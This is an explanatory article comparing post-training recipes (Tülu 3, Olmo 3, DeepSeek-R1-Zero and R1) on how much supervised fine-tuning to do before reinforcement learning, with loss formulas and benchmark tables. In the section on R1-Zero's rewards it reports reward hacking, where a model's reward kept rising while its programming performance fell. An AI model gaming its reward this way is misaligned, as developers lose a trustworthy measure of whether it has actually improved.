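# How much supervised fine-tuning to do before reinforcement learning: Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

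## What supervised fine-tuning does before reinforcement learning: the Tülu 3 pipeline

Developers train a chat assistant or reasoning system in two phases. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions in the same style, because both patterns occur in its training documents. The second phase, post-training, combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

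Anyone who has a base model and a way of scoring its answers must therefore choose how many example responses the model should imitate before reinforcement learning begins. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used almost a million for its Tülu 3 models in November 2024. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1, which started with a few thousand, and R1-Zero, which started with none. Tülu 3 is a good baseline because Ai2 published the data, the code and a copy of the model after every stage, so outsiders can see what each stage added.

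### Imitation, preference and reward

For a prompt $x$ and an example response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the summed negative log-probability of the example's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the example's next token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Tokens the model gave low probability therefore influence training the most, whether they are part of a calculation or only formatting. The loss doesn't depend on whether the response is correct, so the model learns a wrong example as readily as a right one.

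RL needs a score for each response instead of an example to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as an answer checker or a unit test computes the score. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It trains the model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, comparing each probability with its value before DPO training.

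The practice of doing SFT before RL goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on demonstrations written by people, trained a reward model on human rankings of its outputs, and then ran RL against that reward model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes instruction tuning followed by preference training as the standard recipe of early post-training.

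Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning teaches the model several things, which may require different amounts of data. The model learns the format of an answer, which means responding to the question, putting the result where a reader or a checker will look for it, and then stopping. Format can affect measured scores considerably. Lambert and colleagues found that on MATH, a set of competition problems, a more tolerant way of extracting the final answer could raise a reported score by up to 10 points. SFT also teaches the model to follow instructions such as "exactly three paragraphs", to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them, and to do things the base model did badly or not at all.

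The remaining job of SFT is to make correct responses common enough for RL to reinforce. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's RL algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each question. In the simplest form, a response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. If every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, drop such groups from training for this reason. With 16 responses per question, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries produces a correct response in fewer than 2 groups out of 100. If it succeeds once in ten tries, more than 80 groups out of 100 contain one. SFT can raise a model from the first rate to the second, but a better base model can already be at the second rate, and then SFT isn't needed for this purpose.

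### Tülu 3 in order

Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and later 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). The models are now outdated. Tülu 3 8B scored 43.7 on MATH, and a year later Ai2's similarly sized Olmo 3 Think scored 95.1, though it was allowed much longer answers. Tülu 3's record of how each training stage contributed is now more useful than the models.

The Tülu 3 team first gathered about 23 million prompts, of which it used only a small part. Nearly 22 million came from a single collection of synthetic maths problems. The rest included conversations between real users and chatbots, questions from volunteers, and older language-processing exercises. Where a skill lacked material, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new prompts, using about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people to keep them varied. For example, a request might ask for a coding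 problem from the standpoint of a machine learning researcher. The team then searched for overlap with its test questions and either deleted the overlapping prompts or dropped the whole dataset. It removed 11.3% of one maths collection this way.

The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts with responses. Mathematics made up over a third of them, code about 15% and safety about 12%. The team generally kept an existing response if a person or a leading model had written it. GPT-4o wrote most of the other responses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to the synthetic Python problems. Much of the stage was therefore distillation, meaning SFT of one model on a stronger model's responses. Training the 8B model on the full set twice took six hours on 32 GPUs.

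Anyone repeating this stage could make a mistake in how they average the loss. Common training software averaged the loss within each small batch, then averaged those averages, so a token in a short response could count for far more than a token in a long one. Lambert and colleagues switched to a sum over tokens, which weights all tokens equally, and retuned the learning rate to match.

The 8B model was trained with DPO on 271,409 preference pairs. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Each pair matched the highest-rated answer, which was marked as preferred, with a lower-rated one. Some pairs included an answer from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself, which improved results. A model seems to learn more from comparisons that include what it would have written. New prompts also worked slightly better than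 prompts the model had already seen in SFT.

RLVR came last and used 29,946 prompts, about 3% as many as SFT. Half were maths problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check. The reward was 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that DPO had produced. Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to estimate future reward.

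The released checkpoints of the 8B model show how it performed after each stage. IFEval tests whether the model follows constraints that can be checked, AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, and HumanEval tests Python programming. The safety score is the average of six tests.

| Tülu 3 8B | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
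| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The SFT checkpoint already reaches 93% of the final average score. This doesn't mean SFT produced 93% of the improvement, because the comparison omits the base model, which would have scored above zero on most of these tests. DPO adds 4.1 points and RLVR adds 0.4. When the team repeated the 8B SFT run with five random seeds, the averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so the overall gain from RLVR is hardly bigger than the variation between runs. The case for RLVR rests on the skills it trained directly, especially GSM8K. At 70B, the average was 76.2 both before and after RLVR. At 405B, the team used only the MATH problems for RLVR, and the MATH score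 rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in just 75 steps.

RLVR used little data and had a small effect, but it took more compute than SFT and DPO combined. The final 8B run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for SFT and 80 for DPO. The team kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

SFT also helped some skills much more than others, which the average doesn't show. After SFT, the model was still weak at the open-ended chat that AlpacaEval 2 measures, and DPO nearly tripled that score. Programming and safety scores were highest right after SFT, so a developer who measures safety only at that point would overestimate the final model's safety. Safety fell most on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing. On one jailbreak test, Do Anything Now, the score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 at the end of training. The score on XSTest, which also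 penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, rose slightly over the same stages.

### What the examples were worth

Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B SFT model several times, leaving out one kind of data each time, to find out which kinds mattered. Without the safety data, the safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other benchmark score changed by less than two points. Without the maths data, the GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1 and the MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5. Without the conversations from real users, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, with smaller losses on most other skills.

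The prompts written around imaginary people had the largest single effect. Leaving them out cut the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. This result needs the most caution, because the instruction-following part of that data covered the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. Ai2 also wrote a test with 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The model scored 17.6 on it with the data and 18.0 without, so it had learned the 25 constraints rather than the general skill of obeying constraints. The maths examples carried over better. On a separate set of maths questions that the team had kept out of development, the model scored 32.3 with those examples and 23.3 without.

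The team also trained on samples of different sizes from the full mix. The average score was still rising at the full 939,344 prompts, with large gains on GSM8K, although TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, got worse as the data grew. The team stopped there because it had set other prompts aside for preference tuning. These results are evidence for a large SFT stage when training ends with SFT. They do not settle how large the stage must be before a long RL run, because the team did not apply DPO and RLVR to the models trained on smaller samples.

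The choice of base model affected mathematics scores more than anything done after SFT. The same SFT data gave 31.5 on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, 49.4 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and 56.4 with a version of Qwen that had extra maths in its pretraining data. DPO and RLVR together raised the Llama model's score only to 43.7. Advice about how much SFT to do therefore transfers poorly between base models.

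The Tülu 3 team compared two starting points for RL by running RLVR on GSM8K from a DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint that preceded it. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the run from SFT had to move further from its starting point to do so. Starting from the DPO checkpoint also usually gave better results on test problems. So RL can make up for a weaker start on the training problems, but less fully on new ones. Neither run started from the base model.

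### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Ai2 also applied the recipe to Olmo, its own family of language models, whose pretraining data it also publishes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes post-training that follows Tülu 3 but pays more attention to permissive licences and has a longer RLVR stage. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B*, the team used GRPO for the largest model of that generation, instead of the PPO used in Tülu 3.

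Some base models now train on instruction data before post-training begins. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction data among the material for OLMo 2's mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. Olmo 3 went further, including both instructions and written-out reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Such a base model has already been trained to imitate many worked answers, although this training isn't usually counted as SFT.

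In late 2025, Ai2 adapted the recipe for reasoning in Olmo 3, whose Think models write a long chain of thought before answering. Ai2 kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR but enlarged the SFT and RLVR stages. SFT for the 7B model used 2.27 million examples, more than twice as many as Tülu 3, with reasoning written mainly by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and by DeepSeek-R1. DPO used 200,000 preference pairs. RL used about 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and general chat, where a language model judged the responses.

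SFT again accounted for most of the final score. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7B model scored 57.6 after SFT, 62.7 after DPO and 64.6 after RL. On IFEval it scored 77.9, 75.9 and 88.2 after the same stages. RL was no longer a minor final step, however. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues extended the RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1. The score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. They ran out of computing time before the scores levelled off. The safety average rose from 65.3 after DPO to 83.6 after the extended run, whereas Tülu 3's fell, so the later stages do not inevitably reduce safety.

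The same team found a limit to how much SFT helps. When it trained the finished SFT model on more reasoning, generated by the stronger Qwen3 32B, performance fell. The same responses did help as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with much poorer responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the other half. RL also improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. Nathan Lambert, *Tülu 3*'s first author, concluded in the Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo 3* that "neither SFT nor RL is all you need" for models of this medium size. However, the team reached the limit after more than two million SFT examples, so the result is little evidence of how few would have been enough.

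Olmo 3 also has an Instruct branch, meant for short, quick replies without a visible chain of thought. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that this branch starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and is then trained on about 2.2 million more examples. The Instruct model therefore sees about 4.5 million examples in total before any preference tuning or RL.

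In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, a successor with a different architecture, at the base, SFT and DPO stages. The model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, lists no RLVR version. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 recipe clearly improved the new model's knowledge but clearly weakened its extended reasoning, whereas earlier recipes had carried over to each new model with little trouble.

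Ai2 has also started RL directly from a base model. Olmo 3 RL-Zero applies RLVR to the 7B base model without SFT or DPO, in separate runs for maths, code, instruction following and a general mix. Ai2 did this for research rather than to make a better product. Most earlier experiments of this type used base models whose training data outsiders could not inspect, so higher scores might have come from test questions the model had already seen. Ettinger and colleagues removed RL problems that overlapped with the pretraining or mid-training data.

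*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often these models gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test. The 7B base model did so for 39.0% of requests. The Instruct model did so for 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of its training, and the Think model for 8.9% and 7.6%. Nearly all of the drop had happened by the end of the SFT stage, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT itself because each stage also used different data. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT, and their safety varied with the skill that the reward targeted.

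## Skipping supervised fine-tuning: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that DeepSeek trained to reason by RL alone, starting from a base model. The company described it in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September.

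R1-Zero skipped the SFT stage that came first in Tülu 3, so it relied on a prompt, an automatic reward and what the base model had learned in pretraining.

### The training procedure

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It put every training question into the same short template, which introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant that thinks before it answers. The template asked for the reasoning inside "think" tags and the result inside "answer" tags. It gave no advice on how to reason, such as checking the work, because DeepSeek wanted to see what RL would produce without such guidance.

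A program then scored each response. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a maths problem matched the known answer, or whether code passed its tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside the tags. The two rewards had equal weight. The template and the format reward thus taught the model the format without any example responses, which is one of the jobs SFT would otherwise do.

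DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict how good a response is, because it had found that during long RL runs a model can discover responses that score well without being any better. This is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. When DeepSeek later used a reward model for helpfulness, it recorded an example of reward hacking in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell.

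The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes over the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions. The supplement lists only about 88,000, so its list may not match R1-Zero's exact training set.

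The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, and the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000. That is roughly 200 times what Ai2 spent on RLVR for Tülu 3 8B, though DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a far larger model.

### How GRPO learns from a group of responses

Besides subtracting the group's average reward, DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

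$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 8 responses, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If 2 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a correct response counts for more when it is rare. Because the advantage applies to the whole response, a correct answer reached by a faulty argument is reinforced as much as one reached by a sound argument.

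Training then adjusts the model to maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the response under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that wrote it. Maximising this raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. The clipping removes the benefit of changing a probability too much at once. The last term penalises drift from a reference model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could eventually move far from where it started.

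The second network that PPO needs is usually about as large as the model itself. It has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, which is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems with a 16B model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it takes less memory and compute and needs less tuning.

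If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The format reward is a partial exception, because wrong responses can differ in whether they use the tags, so the model can still learn the format from them.

Without SFT, the base model has to produce the first correct responses itself. If it solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is 15% when $p$ is 1% and 97% when $p$ is 20%. DeepSeek-V3-Base was already near a 20% success rate on AIME 2024, with an accuracy of 15.6% at the start of training. Early in the run, the model solved about 55% of the problems at the hardest level of MATH.

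An average can hide questions that the model never solves, so sampling several responses to each training question is useful before deciding whether to skip SFT. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses per question and kept only the questions with 1 to 15 correct responses. Their smallest models failed all 16 tries on problems about graphs (networks of points and links), so the researchers used only larger models for those.

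### Accuracy, length and reflection

In the preprint, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 (the average accuracy of single responses) rises from 15.6% to 71.0%. In the *Nature* version it reaches 77.9%. The gap is about two of the 30 problems, and the reason for it is unclear. It may come from a change in the maximum response length, which DeepSeek doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and response length jumped. However, the two versions report identical scores on MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH) and on two programming tests, which would be surprising if the scores came from different checkpoints. Accuracy on AIME with a majority vote over many responses is also the same in both, at 86.7%.

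Responses grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer responses apparently became common because they were more often correct.

DeepSeek also reports that the model began to reflect on its work by rechecking steps and trying other approaches. In one response from partway through training, the model broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The team counted uses of ten words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found a five- to sevenfold rise. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

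These counts are weak evidence about reasoning. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the surge in "wait" came close to the step at which DeepSeek raised the length limit. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, argue that such keywords correlate only weakly with real checking. They had GPT-4o label the behaviours in the responses instead. In the base model Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses that verified a result or backtracked rose from nearly 0% to about 50% during RL. Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B often did these things before RL, and changed little. So RL can make reflection common where it was very rare, but a model that reflects often after RL may already have done so before it.

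### Readability and general usefulness

R1-Zero's reasoning is hard to read. It sometimes mixes English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and the answer that follows is often just the result, with no explanation for the user. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing comes from pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not favor keeping to one language.

The model is also of little use outside the kinds of problems it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 is a good comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base model with conventional SFT and RL.

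| | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing existing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 70.0 | 24.7 |

R1-Zero is far ahead on problems with a single checkable answer but far behind on instruction following and open-ended chat. Its IFEval score is lower than the base model's 58.6, so RL on reasoning problems seems to have weakened a skill the base model partly had. Its training also didn't reward refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek made R1's output more readable by adding a small SFT stage and a reward for keeping to one language.

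These defects matter less to a developer who wants a research model or a source of correct solutions for training other models. For an assistant that people will use directly, R1-Zero's scores are a strong reason not to stop after this kind of RL.

### Whether examples limit exploration

DeepSeek skipped SFT both to save effort and because it suspected that imitating people would limit what the model could discover. Written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them, and a model that only imitates them is unlikely to find better methods than the ones they use.

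This is plausible because SFT trains the model to imitate its examples. If the examples go straight from question to answer, the model will rarely write a response that stops to check itself, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes.

R1-Zero's results show that RL can work on a strong base model without SFT, but not that SFT would have made the model worse. Testing that would require the same long RL run on a model first fine-tuned on human solutions. DeepSeek-V3 can't serve as the control because it differs from R1-Zero in its RL as well as its SFT.

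Zeng and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, for either 100 or 500 steps, and then applied RL. The fine-tuned models started well ahead of the base model, but as RL continued they levelled off at lower accuracy and with shorter responses than the run without SFT. The model with 500 steps of SFT did worse than the one with 100. Both fine-tuned models also developed less checking and backtracking than the run without SFT. Fine-tuning on a general SFT dataset led to a similar conclusion.

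This supports DeepSeek's argument for one kind of example, short solutions that don't show any checking. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning examples might avoid the problem because they include the behaviour that short solutions leave out.

### Demonstrations in the pretraining data

R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but its base model had already seen a lot of written-out reasoning. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, and says that it allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in the data also contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says that it did not add such text deliberately, but accepts that the base model may have learned indirectly from other companies' models.

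Pretraining on a worked solution uses essentially the same loss as SFT on it, since both train the model to predict the next token. A model trained with "no SFT" has therefore skipped a final round of imitation on selected demonstrations, but it may still have learned from demonstrations in its pretraining data. Ai2 deliberately created this overlap in Olmo 3 by including written-out reasoning in mid-training.

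DeepSeek tested part of this concern by running RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Its pretraining data could not have contained text from o1 or its successors. After about 10,000 RL steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. So RL from a base model can work without leaked reasoning from o1. The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from ordinary worked solutions, which are common on the web.

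Zeng and colleagues tested whether RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already write. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If RL did only that, the base model should catch up when allowed enough tries. On two maths competitions, Mistral-Small-24B after RL was still at least 13 points ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. RL therefore enabled this model to find solutions that the base model would rarely or never have found in 128 attempts.

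### Which base models can skip the stage

In DeepSeek's early attempts at RL from a base model, the responses of 7B and 16B models became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate on AIME. Pure RL began to work with models of 32B, 230B and 671B, although at 32B distillation from R1 worked much better. DeepSeek therefore recommends large base models for pure RL. But it also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that size is only part of the explanation and that a small model can also improve if its pretraining included enough mathematics.

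Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and all ten improved. The table gives the average over six maths benchmarks and, separately, accuracy on AIME 2024 averaged over 32 responses per problem.

| Base model | Six-test average, before → after RL | AIME 2024, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
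| Mistral 7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
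| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Average scores understate the risk of skipping SFT. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 39.7 to 79.2, but its AIME score did not improve. Part of such a gain probably comes from learning the answer format, because weak base models often failed to stop after answering. Mistral 7B's average more than tripled, but its long responses were incoherent text in mixed languages, which accuracy and response length alone would not have revealed.

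The weaker models also needed easier training conditions. Mistral 7B did worse as the training problems got harder, and its training collapsed on the hardest set, as expected from the zero-advantage case in GRPO. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on harder problems. Penalizing any answer outside the required box made training collapse for Llama 3.1 8B and eventually hurt Qwen 2.5 7B, because it also penalized correct answers in the wrong format. Zeng and colleagues rewarded correctness alone and gave the weaker models simpler prompts. DeepSeek's format reward worked with a 671B model, but it is risky for a small one.

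Rahman and colleagues studied what happens when the reward is also poor. They trained Qwen and Llama models on only eight problems, with wrong reference answers for up to 90% of the problems, or with the model's own majority answer instead of a known answer. When trained on eight maths problems, the Qwen 2.5 1.5B base model kept improving for 170 steps and gained 32.1 points on MATH-500. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's correct answers often came with reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that it had memorised the eight answers.

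To find a preparation that would help Llama, the team then fine-tuned the 3B base model on 43,500 maths prompts, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. After SFT on the traces, the model made modest gains from RL on eight problems and from RL with majority voting, while after SFT on solutions alone it gained nothing or got worse. Adding 52 billion tokens of maths pretraining before the SFT made the traces much more effective, and only this combination also worked when 70% of the problems had wrong labels. The extra pretraining followed by SFT on solutions alone helped only modestly, and only with the wrong labels.

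These results fit what Zeng and colleagues found about short solutions, but they don't establish that Llama always needs SFT. The instruction-tuned Llama did learn something general from 512 or more correctly labeled problems. The experiment also didn't run RL directly on the Llama base model, because that model didn't follow the required format reliably enough, so it compares kinds of SFT rather than SFT with no SFT.

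A base model may also be ready to skip SFT in one subject but not in another. Poor rewards hurt Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, whose extra pretraining was in maths, much more on graph problems than they hurt Qwen models on maths and science. Before skipping SFT, a developer would need to check the base model's success rate on the kind of problem it will be trained on.

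## Using a small supervised set first: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the model DeepSeek built for people to use, starting from the same base model as R1-Zero. Its training opened with a "cold start", which here means a small SFT stage on reasoning examples before RL. (Some authors confusingly use the phrase for having no SFT at all.) There were four stages, and DeepSeek has published scores for the checkpoint after each:

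1. SFT on a few thousand long reasoning examples (checkpoint Dev1).
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language (Dev2).
3. A second SFT stage on about 800,000 examples, starting again from the base model (Dev3).
4. RL with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness (the released R1).

### Building the cold-start set

The examples came mostly from R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues write in their supplement that they collected thousands of varied reasoning prompts and sampled several R1-Zero responses to each, at a temperature of 1.0 so that the responses would differ. They kept only responses with a correct final answer and a readable format. They compared mathematical answers with a computer algebra program and used simple rules to remove responses that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

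Human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning as natural, first-person conversation. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest using those examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated the reasoning into the language of the question. R1-Zero usually ended with only the result, so the team had DeepSeek-V3 add a short worked solution for the reader, with instructions not to add any reasoning of its own.

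The team gathered 7,655 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test cases. The team kept the tests that known correct solutions passed and known faulty ones failed. For trivial questions such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote very short reasoning.

Describing the set as "a few thousand examples" understates the work behind it. R1-Zero, which supplied the reasoning, took about two and a half times as many GPU-hours to train as R1, which took 41,000. Creating the SFT data took another 5,000. A developer without a model like R1-Zero needs another source of long reasoning. DeepSeek also tried prompting existing models, either by showing them a long worked example or by asking them directly to reflect and verify. It gives the size of the set only as "thousands" and reports no experiment with other sizes.

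### Two reasons for the cold start

DeepSeek has given different reasons for this stage. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* says that the cold start avoids an unstable early phase of RL from the base model and led to better performance than R1-Zero's. In the later supplement, Guo and colleagues call the motivation "primarily product-driven". They say users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person thinking, so R1 often writes "I", where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. They warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, because DeepSeek engineered it and it is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

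The reason for the cold start matters to anyone copying the method. If RL is unstable without one, every developer needs it, but if its purpose is to give the model a pleasant style, a research model can do without it. The stage-by-stage scores in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* help to distinguish between these two reasons. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1: cold start | Dev2: first RL | Dev3: second SFT | R1: final RL |
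|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning on only a few thousand cold-start examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before any RL. The fine-tuned model also already scored far above R1-Zero on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, which fits the goal of building a usable product.

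The claim of better performance holds only for some skills. On LiveCodeBench, the model beat R1-Zero right after the cold start, with most of the gain on problems of medium and high difficulty. On AIME, the model scored 74.0 after the first RL stage, above the 71.0 reported for R1-Zero in the preprint but below the 77.9 in the revised version. On CNMO, even the finished R1 scored about nine points below R1-Zero. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the cold start, because R1's first RL stage also rewarded language consistency and limited responses to 32,768 tokens, half of R1-Zero's final limit.

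R1-Zero trained successfully without a cold start, so the early instability did not prevent reinforcement learning from working for a model of this size. R1 took less compute to train than R1-Zero, which is consistent with faster learning from a better start, but shorter responses also save compute.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

For the first RL stage, DeepSeek largely repeated R1-Zero's procedure and added a language-consistency reward:

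$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 100 words in the wrong language gets a language consistency reward of 0.9. DeepSeek adds this to the accuracy reward, where a correct answer scores 1, so a correct answer counts for much more than a few stray words. But when every response in a GRPO group is correct, training favours the ones with the largest share of words in the target language.

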